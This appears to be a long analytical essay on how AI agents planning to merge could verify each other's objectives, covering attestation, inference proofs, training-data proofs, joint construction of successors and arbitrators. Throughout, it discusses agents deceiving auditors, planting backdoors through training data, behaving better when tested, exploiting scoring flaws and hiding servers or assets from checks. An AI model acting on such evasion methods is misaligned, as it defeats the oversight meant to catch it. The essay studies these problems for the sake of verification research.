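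The ambiguity becomes serious when the consequences of some actions change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever expected rewards someone picks for those actions, there is a reward function that produces them and still fits the earlier evidence perfectly. This is true even if the auditor knew the exact long-run value that the agent placed on every action in the old environment. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, as they do in the valley.

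An auditor can reduce the ambiguity by observing the agent in several environments. For instance, it could run a copy of the trust's delegate in a simulated valley with pumps and see whether the copy drains the wetland. It could also have the copy choose between gambles over the outcomes the copy can reach. But pooling two agents' resources is likely to create options that neither had before, and the auditor can only test the ones it thinks of.

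These methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, a procedure that turns a reward function into actions. If the planner could be anything, every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. An agent that floods the valley might like wetland and plan well, or it might hate wetland and always choose the worst plan by its own standards. Watching it in more environments may not help, since it could choose the worst plan in all of them.

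Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot find the sensible explanation by choosing the simplest one. The perverse explanation is about as simple, because it only reverses both the reward function and the planner. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as one in which the agent has no preferences and follows a fixed rule. Their argument is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language. They conclude that an observer must add assumptions about the planner or the reward function that behaviour alone cannot supply.

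This problem matters when two agents merge, because they copy the objective into a successor that has its own planner. A competent successor given the reversed reward function would keep the valley dry. Someone who only wants to predict the trust's delegate can ignore the problem, because all the explanations predict the same actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, who make systematic mistakes. We can reasonably assume that an AI agent that has acquired a lot of resources is usually competent, which rules out the perverse explanation. But competence does not establish whether the trust's delegate wants wetland or restorations. Inspecting its learned weights might show which, if the network represents one of these goals and not the other. If its training never separated the two goals, the weights may not contain an answer.

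### When the counterpart wants to be checked

The main reply to these results is that they concern arbitrary or hostile systems. An agent that wants to merge has a reason to make itself easy to check. It can use a design that permits proofs, supply a proof itself, or accept restrictions on the successor.

This is a convincing reply to the objection based on Rice's theorem, because the cooperative's delegate needs a proof about only one program rather than a method that works for all of them.

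The reply is weaker against NP-completeness. A helpful counterpart can do the searching, but if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some networks have the desired property but no short proof of it. For the aircraft networks, a proof could list every split and show that no case breaks the property. Katz and colleagues hoped to produce proofs that others could check in this way. A willing agent could avoid networks that need impractically long proofs, though it might have to accept a less capable network.

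Proofs help least with identifiability, because someone must first decide what to prove. An agent could conceivably prove that its network never assigns an outcome a value above 1, since this is a statement about the network's outputs. That proof would rule out the value of 10 that the trust's network might assign to wetland in a drought, but it would not show whether the delegate wants wetland or restorations.

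The reply also does not distinguish honest agents from liars, who may want to merge even more because they expect to take everything. A liar can't prove a false statement to a reliable checker, but it can prove a true statement that leaves something out. The trust's delegate might prove that its network agrees with the table at every normal level of rainfall, without covering droughts. The cooperative's delegate should therefore choose the statement to be proved, but the proof will still protect it only against the dangers it thought to include.

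The cooperative's delegate could also treat a failure to supply the proof as a sign of dishonesty. How much it learns depends on how many honest agents could have supplied one. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that its counterpart is honest, and that liars can never supply the proof. If 90 per cent of honest agents could supply it, a failure lowers the delegate's confidence to about 29 per cent. If only 5 per cent could, its confidence falls only to about 79 per cent, and refusing every agent that failed would turn away nearly all honest partners. Agents based on today's large networks can't supply such proofs, however honest they are.

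Restrictions have the advantage of binding honest and dishonest agents equally. If a filter keeps at least one third of the valley as farmland, the cooperative's delegate should get a utility of at least 0.6, twice what it expects from going to court. It could then reasonably merge while knowing little about the other delegate's objectives. But if the trust's delegate has lied about U2, the successor might obey the filter while defeating its purpose, for example by keeping the fields but diverting the water that irrigates them. The delegates could add rules to close this and other loopholes, but they would gradually be writing the kind of detailed contract they had hoped to avoid by merging.

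## What can hardware attestation prove, and what does it leave open?

A proof about a network, or a filter on its output, protects a merger partner only if that network or filter is the one running. Remote attestation lets the partner check this from a distance. A processor signs a report of the software and data it has loaded, and the partner compares the report with what it has inspected. Companies can already rent hardware that does this. However, each report covers only one machine, and an agent may control many.

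Before merging, an agent might want evidence for four separate claims about its counterpart.

| Claim | Evidence available today | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected model is loaded on this machine | A report signed by the processor | Somebody has tampered with the processor |
| The model produced this output | A signed output or a mathematical proof | Another program decides what happens next |
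| The model came from this training run | Training records and partial retraining | The records omit a small amount of data |
| Nothing else controls the agent's resources | No general method | A second computer has the same passwords |

### How remote attestation works

Suppose the trust's delegate has given the cooperative's delegate a copy of its learned weights to audit. The trust's delegate runs on its own server, and the cooperative's delegate wants to know whether that server uses the same weights. The server needs a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the processor encrypts so that the rest of the machine can't read or alter it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a procedure that the two delegates could follow:

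1. The processor contains a secret signing key that software cannot extract. The manufacturer publishes a key that anyone can use to check the signatures.
2. As the environment starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible.
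3. The software creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the environment. The processor signs a report containing the software's hash and the public key.
4. The cooperative's delegate checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it has inspected.
5. The trust's delegate encrypts its learned weights so that only the environment can read them, and sends them in. The software computes their hash, and the processor signs a second report containing it.
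6. The cooperative's delegate compares this hash with that of the weights it audited. If they match, the environment has loaded exactly the same weights.

The cooperative's delegate can also send a random number for the processor to include in the report, which prevents the trust's delegate from reusing an old report.

In this procedure the processor measures the software, and the software measures the learned weights. The cooperative's delegate therefore has to read the software, which is ordinary code and far easier to understand than a neural network. The software should also hash the agent's instructions and its list of tools, because agents with different aims can run on the same weights. Stored memories are harder to attest because they change as the agent works, and a report signed at startup doesn't cover later changes. The software would have to log each change and have the processor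 sign the log.

A matching hash means that whatever the auditor learned about its copy also applies to the model on the server. If the auditor misjudged the copy's objective, the model on the server has the same undetected objective.

### What confidential computing costs

Companies sell this protection as confidential computing. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines on server processors. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 graphics processors (GPUs), which run large AI models, can extend the protection to the model's calculations. On a machine with Intel and Nvidia chips, the remote party checks one signed report from each.

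Confidential computing on GPUs has improved quickly. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that it could not yet protect several GPUs working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a server with eight B200s, with the protection on and off. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. When running models, the protection slowed a well-configured system by 1 to 3 per cent, but standard software settings could raise the loss to 30 or 40 per cent. It slowed training on all eight GPUs by 10 to 13 per cent.

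The wide range comes mostly from communication, because encryption barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. Each command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test, one step of text generation needed about 181 commands, and the protected system took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one when the commands were sent separately. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands together, the protected system was only 4 per cent slower.

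Other measurements also suggest a moderate slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that H100s lost 4 to 8 per cent of their throughput with the protection on, and less when they processed longer inputs or more requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger slowdown. At a fixed rate of requests, the system generated 18 to 21 per cent more text with the protection off. Wang, Waqas and Smith had disabled Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, so they do not claim that their setup was fully secure. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that adding attestation to an already protected machine did not slow the model further.

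Two agents about to commit everything they own could easily accept any of these overheads. A bigger problem is that the tests used at most one server, while a large agent may run on hundreds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently.

### Proving where an output came from

The same hardware can attest to individual outputs. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the processor signs a statement linking the model's hash to the prompt and the answer, but the recipient still has to trust the processor.

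A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each output, the owner supplies a proof that a network with those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. The table gives times for three proof systems, reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), *DiFR* (2025) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

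| Proof system | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run of the network |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one run of the network |
| ZKTorch | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 150 seconds per token |

The 388-second proof takes its recipient only 2.4 seconds to verify. But *DiFR* estimates that if every token needs its own proof, proving a 2,000-token answer from the larger Llama-2 model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments.

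Proofs have become faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in 599 seconds, against 3,601 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware. *NanoZK* (2026) lists a zkLLM time of 16 seconds for a model of that size on a powerful GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs for realistic language models as increasingly practical but still at an early stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the technique still needs research and development, and reports that none of the four vendors it studied offered it.

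*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a faster method. The owner commits to all the activations from a run, then reveals only those along a path through the network for the recipient to check. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes about 12. But the recipient has to accept an assumption about how neural networks behave, which experiments support, whereas zkLLM relies on standard cryptography.

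Proof speed matters less for a merger than for a chatbot, because the agents may need proof of only one decision. At 150 seconds per token, an agent could prove a 2,000-token decision to merge in about three and a half days. The proof would show that the audited model wrote "I accept the merger", but a different program might control the agent's bank accounts.

### Auditing a model without seeing it

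Schnabl and colleagues designed their audit to avoid exposing a model's learned weights. The model's owner sends the encrypted weights to a trusted execution environment, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and the code that scores the answers. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result. The processor then signs a statement linking this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

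The auditor never sees the weights, and the owner can't train the model to pass because the questions are hidden from the owner. Anyone who later uses the model can get signed evidence that the answers come from the model that got the audit score.

In the river valley, the cooperative's delegate could submit hundreds of questions about droughts, floods and water rights, and learn how often the trust's delegate chose as U2 predicts. A single score reveals little else about the model, but it also prevents the auditor from following up on a strange answer. If the environment allowed follow-up questions, every reply would reveal more about the model. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users may be able to extract information about a model through its answers.

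Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens with a compressed version of Llama-3.1 cost $5.80. The same model cost $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave, and an uncompressed version cost $0.12 on a GPU. They expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times the ordinary cost, and the later measurements on H100s and B200s suggest it could be far lower.

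Compression also changes the model. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. The environment can sign a statement that the compressed version came from the uncompressed one, but a merger partner would still have to assume that both have the same objective.

The signature guarantees that a particular model got a particular score on a specific test. The test could still be a poor one, or the model could recognise it and behave better than usual. The cooperative's delegate could get more from the audit by sending in an AI auditor like those in AuditBench, whose best tools needed only text access to the model. The auditor could question the model inside the environment and release only its conclusions, but it would be no better at finding hidden objectives there than outside.

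### Checking how a model was trained

An auditor can use training data to decide what to look for, but a dishonest owner could supply false records. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, in which a developer shows copies of the weights saved at different points in training, and a verifier repeats some of the steps between them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers using this method to check that a developer trained only on approved data, and points out that checking every step means repeating the whole training run.

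In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a more demanding goal called proof of training data. The trainer must convince a verifier that a particular dataset, and no other, produced the final weights. The trainer hands over the data, the code and saved copies of the weights (checkpoints). The verifier then runs several checks that take much less compute than repeating the training.

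- The trainer must calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of the data gives a completely different order, so the trainer can't easily invent an innocent dataset that leads to the same final weights.
- A network fits text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it.
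- The verifier looks for unusually large jumps between checkpoints and repeats the training for the suspicious stretches.

The new tests need about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training run when the verifier samples one per cent of the data. Repeating suspicious stretches takes additional computation.

Choi and colleagues tried these checks on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and confirmed the memory effect in models of up to a billion weights. They could detect a trainer who joined two separate runs, invented checkpoints or skipped some of the data. Repeating the training also exposed a stretch in which 5 per cent of the data was undeclared code.

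However, the checks can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training, or small direct changes to the weights. Either could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because nobody can fix the data in advance. This gap is serious for AI agents because developers often use reinforcement learning to train them to pursue goals. The verifier also needs access to the data and the weights, and hardware that can repeat parts of the training.

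*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) says that research on training proofs was just beginning and that developers mostly made general claims about their data that nobody could verify.

Another approach is to have newer processors sign records during training. Schnabl and colleagues say the step in their procedure that attests to compression could also cover fine-tuning. The environment would sign hashes of the model from before and after fine-tuning, and could add a hash of the data. Asad and Grunseid's figures suggest that training this way on one server would take only 10 to 13 per cent longer. A chain of such records could in principle include reinforcement learning too, because the environment could log the data as the model generated it. But the owner must decide to do this before training starts, and most existing models have no such records.

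Even a complete and genuine record would only narrow the range of possible objectives. If the trust's delegate had trained only in simulated valleys without pumps, its record would fit a desire for wetland and a desire for restorations equally well. If some valleys had pumps and the developer rewarded the delegate for leaving those valleys wet, a desire for restorations would be much less likely. The record still wouldn't show how the delegate would compare wetland with something that never came up in training.

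A training record is most useful for exposing deliberate deception. If the auditors in AuditBench had read the documents and conversations that taught each model its hidden behaviour, they could have identified most of the behaviours. A dishonest owner would leave this material out of the record, and in a large training run the omitted part could be too small for Choi and colleagues' checks to detect.

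### Looking for a second system

An agent relying on attestation needs to trust the processor, its signing key and the software that computes the hashes. Experts can test all of these. The agent also relies on other facts that determine what the result means, such as whether the attested server is the only computer that can spend the trust's money. Improving the checking mechanism does not establish those facts.

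In comments on *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay about cooperation between AIs, Nisan Stiennon points out that an AI could display a cooperative program as its own source code and then defect, which is the same problem as in Clifton's example of the two robots. Stiennon suggests that an AI could combine secure hardware, inspections of the factories that make the chips, and proofs about the chips' design to prove that it is the program it displays.

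Hardware attestation could establish which program runs on a given machine. But an agent might pass every check on one server while a second, unchecked server holds the same passwords. Intel's attestation lets owners identify the machines they control, but an owner can leave some out.

Participants in a forum discussion of this problem noticed the same asymmetry. An agent can keep detailed logs to show that it is running a certain program, but not that it is running nothing else. One participant proposed using up the agent's spare computing power. Suppose the trust's delegate has 1,000 GPUs and the audited model needs 600. The cooperative's delegate could send a constant supply of puzzles that take the other 400 GPUs to solve but are easy to check. If the answers arrive on time, no GPUs should be free for a second model.

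Others replied that the agent might know a faster way to solve the puzzles. If it needed only 200 GPUs, it would have 200 left. The test would also leave an honest agent with no spare capacity to defend itself, so the test could last only a short time. Both sides would also have to know how many GPUs exist.

Even a perfect version of this test would not prevent an unauthorized transfer of money, the betrayal most relevant to a merger. A short script could make the transfer with almost none of the computing power that a second AI model needs. It could run on a laptop or wait until the test was over. A human employee who remembered a password could also make the transfer.

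Making a second system powerless may be easier than proving that none exists. Software in a trusted execution environment can create a private key that never leaves the environment. The trust's delegate could move its digital assets to accounts that accept only this key, and a hidden server that had the old passwords could then do nothing with the assets. The cooperative's delegate would need to confirm that the assets had moved and that the attested software used the key only as agreed. Both tasks are much narrower than searching the world for other computers.

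This works best for assets that a digital key fully controls. Regardless of who holds the key, a bank may restore an account to its legal owner, and people near the valley can operate a pump by hand. The trust's delegate could also have given some of its money to an ally before the check, or kept a copy of its learned weights that could later compete with the successor. The cooperative's delegate can insist on a list of assets and refuse to count anything it cannot verify, but it can't verify that the list is complete.

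### Trusting the chip and whoever holds it

Attestation also replaces some of the trust between two agents with trust in a chip maker. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could produce valid reports for software that no processor had loaded. If one agent had influence over the manufacturer, that agent's attestations would be very weak evidence. The agents depend on the manufacturer for as long as the chip is in use. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that when trusted components need a security fix, Intel issues signed updates, which users must install before others can rely on attestation.

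Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a merger partner can choose which attestation to trust. But every additional machine receives the secret weights and questions, and a flaw in any one machine could leak them.

For a merger, the greatest weakness of hardware attestation is its exposure to physical attacks by whoever holds the server. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel also called the attacks out of scope and did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It acknowledged that they could expose attestation keys, although an optional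 setting on its newer processors gives additional protection against some of the attacks. When researchers extended one attack to newer processors that October, Intel (2025) did not change its position.

The companies do fix other problems. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit through software and lists updates that correct it. AMD has also made an exception for one physical attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the attack is outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent, but the company released extra protections in December 2025.

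A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company can reasonably ignore physical attacks, because the company guards its buildings and would lose its customers if it broke into the servers they rent. In a merger, the agent under inspection may own the server, and it could gain everything the other agent has by forging a single report.

Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to check how well the machine is physically protected. Two merging agents could therefore insist on servers in a guarded building that neither owns. Both would need to trust the building's owner and guards, and to have equal influence over them. If only two merged groups remained, as in the case that worried Dai, there would be no neutral owner, and the agents would have to guard the machines together.

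## Could agents make verification cheaper by building a successor together or redesigning themselves?

Two agents with no neutral party to guard a machine for them can guard it together and jointly build a new system on it. Because both watch the construction, neither has to rely on a system that its rival made in private. An agent could also prepare for a merger alone by making itself legible enough for an outsider to check its objective with acceptable effort. Both approaches work best with readable code and run into problems with learned weights.

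### Building under observation

Joint construction developed from a procedure that Tim Freeman proposed on the mailing list where Dai first wrote about merging. Freeman wanted agent A to be able to prove to agent B what source code A runs, which A cannot do just by displaying the code. In his procedure, A builds a copy of itself from scratch while B monitors the work. A then gives the copy all its resources and shuts down. B knows what code the copy runs because B saw every part go in.

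Dai pointed out that a merger needs only one change to this procedure. B also hands over its resources and shuts down, and the new system runs code that both agents have accepted. A comment in the online discussion *freaky fairness* draws the same conclusion, that proving source code and merging rely on one technology, and calls it "secure joint construction". The full procedure has four steps:

1. The agents bargain over the successor's design, including the shares.
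2. They build it in a place that both can observe.
3. They transfer their resources to it, perhaps gradually.
4. The original agents shut down.

The third step looks dangerous, since one agent might transfer everything while the other keeps its resources. Dai's safeguard is to program the successor to carry out the agreement only if both agents have transferred their resources. If only one has, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have.

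In the river valley, suppose that the delegates have agreed on equal shares, and that each would get 0.3 by going to court.

| Who transfers | What the successor does | Cooperative's delegate gets | Trust's delegate gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Farms one third of the valley | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Only the cooperative's delegate | Goes to court for the cooperative | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only the trust's delegate | Goes to court for the trust | 0.30 | 0.30 |
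| Neither | Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Neither delegate can lose by transferring, whatever the other does, and each gains if the other transfers too, so neither has to predict whether the other will keep its word.

Dai also sketched a version simple enough to analyse as a game. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player then decides whether to let the machine play the Prisoner's Dilemma on its behalf. If both send the same program, one that cooperates only when both players let it play for them, then with the payoffs used earlier each gets 2 by doing so. If only one player lets the machine play, the machine defects and the other player gets at most 0. Like Tennenholtz's approach, this requires the two programs to match exactly, but agents that have just agreed on a design already have the same text.

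Building a successor together can also give the paperclip and staple AIs the fair coin they needed. Each AI secretly chooses 0 or 1, and the successor adds the two numbers. It makes paperclips if the sum is even and staples if it is odd. As long as one AI chooses at random, each outcome has a 50% chance, whatever the other chooses.

### What the agents still have to check

Building a successor together makes verification easier mainly because an agent no longer has to predict its counterpart's future conduct. Once A has given up everything and shut down, its intentions have no further effect. A hidden virus that would have restored A's old goals can't run either, unless A copied it into the successor or onto another machine. Dai had this in mind when he judged the successor easier to check than an existing AI.

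Building a successor together does not determine each agent's share or reveal whether U2 was reported falsely. Dai later explained that he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining.

Joint construction might help with claims about the disagreement point, though. Suppose A says it has a secret advantage of the kind Fearon described, one it would lose by revealing. Participants in forum discussions have suggested that B could build a successor while A watches, and that this successor would be bound to give A a larger share if an agreed check confirmed the claim. Others objected that A gives something away just by saying it has an advantage, and that B has to expose its own code before A can trust the promise.

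*Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure that would let people trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes a "negotiation box" for a similar problem. Each side creates an AI proxy that it trusts, and the proxies bargain over private information in a secure setting. If the box released only the final terms, neither side would learn the other's secrets. But both sides would have to trust the box, so they might need to build it together before bargaining over the successor.

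Hidden assets also remain a problem, because the safeguard works only if the successor can tell whether a transfer is complete. If the trust's delegate leaves a tenth of its money with a copy of itself on an unlisted server, the successor finds nothing missing and carries out the agreement. Neither watching the construction site nor hardware attestation would reveal such a server.

### When the successor is a trained network

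The early discussions of joint construction assumed that the builders would write the successor's objective as code. If the builders train a network instead, they can observe every training example and every weight change and still not know what objective the network has acquired. They then face the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its builders intended, when neither builder can interpret the system.

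Agents that build a successor together start from a better position than an agent auditing a rival. They choose the training data together, so no part of the record is missing. They can save as many checkpoints as they like, train several versions and test each one before it controls anything. In effect, they have the evidence a developer has about its own model, although Anthropic cannot rule out severe hidden misalignment in its models even with that evidence.

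The two agents also have a common interest in finding most kinds of error. A successor that pursues something neither of them wants would harm both, so they can pool their auditors and share what they find, whereas agents that audit each other have reason to withhold information. But an agent still gains by hiding an error in its own favour, as the cooperative's delegate would if it discovered that the successor favours farmland slightly more than the agreed sum does.

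Either agent could also try to bias the training, for example by proposing data that plants a backdoor. The other agent would see the data but might not recognise the backdoor. The agents can reduce this risk if both must approve all the data and if they combine secret numbers, as in the coin toss, to set the network's random starting weights. These measures don't help if one agent understands training much better than the other and can foresee effects that its partner misses.

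A commenter on Paulson's question proposed combining the outputs of the agents' existing networks, which might avoid training a new objective. Dai has suggested a similar method, in which each agent first isolates the part of its network that encodes its utility function. He added that the agents would probably still need to look inside the networks to set each one's share of the combined output. One reason is that the shares depend on the scale of each network's outputs, and an auditor who has seen outputs between 0 and 1 in a million tests cannot be sure that 1 is the maximum.

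Even if both networks were accurate, the successor would have to learn to act on their scores. If the agents trained it to produce outcomes that the networks score highly, it might learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, as the model in the 2025 auditing game did.

Training also weakens Dai's safeguard, because neither agent could prove in advance that a trained successor would act exactly as A would if B failed to transfer. The agents could implement the safeguard in ordinary code instead. A short program in attested hardware could hold the keys to both sides' assets, release them to the successor once both lists were complete, and otherwise return them to their owners. The program doesn't have to imitate either agent, so B can't use it to study A's plans for acting alone. The originals would have to keep running until the release, but that delay seems a small drawback if the handover doesn't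 depend on interpreting a network.

### Whether the problem returns in another form

In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that building a successor together just raises the original problem again, because an agent that cannot trust its counterpart has no obvious reason to trust a successor the counterpart helped build. The counterpart could secretly build a second successor that serves it alone, or fail to shut down. The participant also doubted that two adversaries with very different goals could agree on a design.

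Another participant replied that the two situations give the agents different opportunities to cheat. When A inspects B on B's own machines, B controls what A sees and has a strong incentive to deceive A. B also exposes its private workings to a rival. On neutral ground, both watch a third system that neither controls, and they reveal little beyond the technology they use to cooperate. This participant also thought the originals would not need to shut down, because the successor could work with both of them and would eventually outcompete them.

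The reply is convincing about the joint successor, since neither agent can prepare the evidence in advance when the system doesn't exist until both are watching. It is less convincing about a second successor on a distant server, which building on neutral ground would not reveal. That second successor might even have an advantage over the joint one if it alone knew that a conflict was coming.

The same participant proposed comparing the options by asking how likely each agent is to catch a betrayal before it takes effect. In the earlier example of two agents dividing one unit of a resource, A gets 0.5 from an honest merger and 0.2 alone. Suppose that a successful betrayal would win A the whole unit, and that a failed one would leave it with 0.2. If B catches a fraction p of betrayals, A expects this from attempting one:

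(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.2

This falls below 0.5 once p exceeds 0.625, so B can deter A without catching every betrayal. If A would get 0.45 alone, it has less to lose by being caught, and p must exceed about 0.91. Observers who watch the whole construction should do better with the successor than the AuditBench auditors did with finished models, but p must also account for betrayals away from the construction site.

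### Becoming legible

An agent that expects to merge one day could redesign itself before it meets a partner. Dai thought competition would push agents to do this. Even if some AIs' objectives were too entangled with the rest of their networks to isolate, he saw no reason why other AIs couldn't have cleanly separable objectives and be nearly as intelligent. The AIs with separable objectives could merge with one another, coordinate better and outcompete the rest.

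This pressure depends on how much an agent loses by being legible and how much it gains by merging. Suppose an agent gets 0.2 alone and 0.5 from a merger, that only legible agents can merge, and that a legible design reduces both figures by a tenth. The redesign is worthwhile if the agent has more than about a 7 per cent chance of finding a legible partner. If a merger would bring only 0.21, the redesign is never worthwhile.

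Developers now compete mainly on what their models can do, which can favour designs that may be harder to interpret, such as looped transformers. Dai's argument depends on merging already being a common and valuable option.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that merging depends more on whether agents are legible than on whether they maximise a utility function. If an agent's utility function were buried in a neural network, nobody could use it to design a successor. Ngo compares legible agents to companies, which can merge fairly easily because they come close to having one simple goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages once united countries, such as the kingdoms that became Spain, because the rulers' fairly simple interests stood in for the messy interests of everyone else.

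These examples also show that an objective that is easy to check can leave out things that matter. A royal marriage might serve the two families well but most of their subjects badly. If the trust's delegate replaced everything it cares about in the valley with the number of flooded hectares, the cooperative's delegate could easily check its objective, but the successor might then flood the land in a way that doesn't suit wading birds. Dai worries that agents, including humans, will feel pressure to simplify their goals in order to join a winning coalition before they understand what those goals should be.

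Ngo is more hopeful, because few existing agents would want their own goals simplified, so they all have a reason to limit this kind of competition. That seems right about what they would want, but limiting competition requires an agreement that someone has to verify, and agents with complex, unreadable goals would have trouble making one.

Redesign also requires an agent to know its own objective. An agent made of learned weights may be no better than an outsider at reading them. If it writes down what it believes it wants and builds a legible version of itself from that description, it may get its own objective wrong. This is easier than a merger because no rival is trying to deceive the agent, but the agent still has to work out an objective from learned weights.

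In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), Leskelä expects that early advanced systems could be as opaque as human brains and poor at making credible commitments, even if they surpass people in other ways. They might be worse at this than people, who share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups. Later systems might understand the principles of intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves in a more compact and transparent form, and the prospect of better deals would give them a reason to do so.

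One argument for her forecast, from research on interpretable models, is that when many different models can do a task equally well, some of them are probably easy to understand. Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence, especially when agents also compete on efficiency, and notes that a compact design isn't necessarily easy to understand.

Leskelä's doubts about modular designs apply to Dai's argument. An agent divided into parts might let others inspect each part separately, including the part that holds its objective. But Leskelä thinks an effective agent's reasoning is unlikely to divide so neatly, and that an agent might use trustworthy parts in underhanded ways. In the river valley, the trust's delegate could reveal an objective module that matches U2 exactly, while its planning module ignores the objective module's output whenever a drought begins. The cooperative's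 delegate would then also have to inspect the connections between the modules. If only the objective module went into the successor, though, the old planner would no longer matter, so modularity may be more useful for a merger than for an ordinary promise.

Leskelä also points out that an agent could change something in its environment before becoming transparent. For instance, it might lend money to an ally on secret terms and then erase its own record of the loan. An inspector could then read the redesigned agent perfectly and find no trace of the loan, and searching everywhere else would take a lot of effort.

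Greater legibility could also help agents that rewrite themselves to demand unfair terms, since the tactic works only if others can see the rewrite. Leskelä thinks threats are generally harder to verify than cooperative offers, because verification often needs the other side's help and the target of a threat can refuse to look. With joint construction, the target can refuse by not helping to build the successor.

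### A more capable arbitrator

If agents remain too complex for one another to read, they could create a system with far more computing power to do it for them. Leskelä calls this system an arbitrator. It would only judge whether an agent meant to keep a commitment, and would have no goals of its own and not punish anyone. For a merger, the agents would also want it to report each side's objective and disagreement point.

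The agents would build the arbitrator together. Leskelä thinks that if several agents of similar ability take part, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. As with a jointly built successor, the builders cannot read the arbitrator if it is a trained network. But unlike agents that build a successor, they can test the arbitrator on models with objectives they planted themselves, as researchers test auditors, and they don't have to give it their resources.

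Nobody knows how much more capable the arbitrator would need to be. Leskelä observes that people, with their much larger brains, still don't understand most of what happens in the 302 neurons of a nematode worm, although biologists have mapped the connections. She therefore expects an arbitrator to rely partly on an agent's origins and history, and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. Its verdicts would be probabilities, so the agents would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

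The arbitrator could require too many resources to be practical. It has to stay well ahead of the agents it judges, so it must grow whenever they do, and they have to sustain it with what they gain by cooperating. As they complete the most valuable deals, the remaining gains may no longer be enough. Leskelä suggests that this might not matter much, because agents may need the arbitrator only during an unstable early period. Mergers fit this suggestion well, since each pair of agents merges only once and every merger leaves fewer agents to check.

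Agents might also rely on a network of partial trust, which Leskelä thinks could take fewer resources. Suppose A and C cannot read each other, but B shares many components with A and has a long history with C. B can then vouch for each to the other. This saves computation, but B can demand a share of the gains. Under Roger Myerson's rule for dividing gains when only some parties can communicate, each of the three gets a third if A and C could gain 1 unit by cooperating and can reach each other only through B. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each link is right nine times in ten and the errors are independent, both links are right only 81 per cent of the time.

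### How capability changes the check

Some of these proposals depend on agents becoming clever enough to design transparent systems. But Ngo argues that deception improves as fast as detection, which would leave agents no better at learning the goals of equally capable agents.

Heller and Mohlin (2019) modelled this kind of contest mathematically in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. Members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a game. Each has its own preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce its payoff more. A player can deceive only an opponent at a lower level, and doesn't always succeed. A successful deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If neither player deceives the other, both see each other's preferences perfectly. Types of player that do well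 become more common over time.

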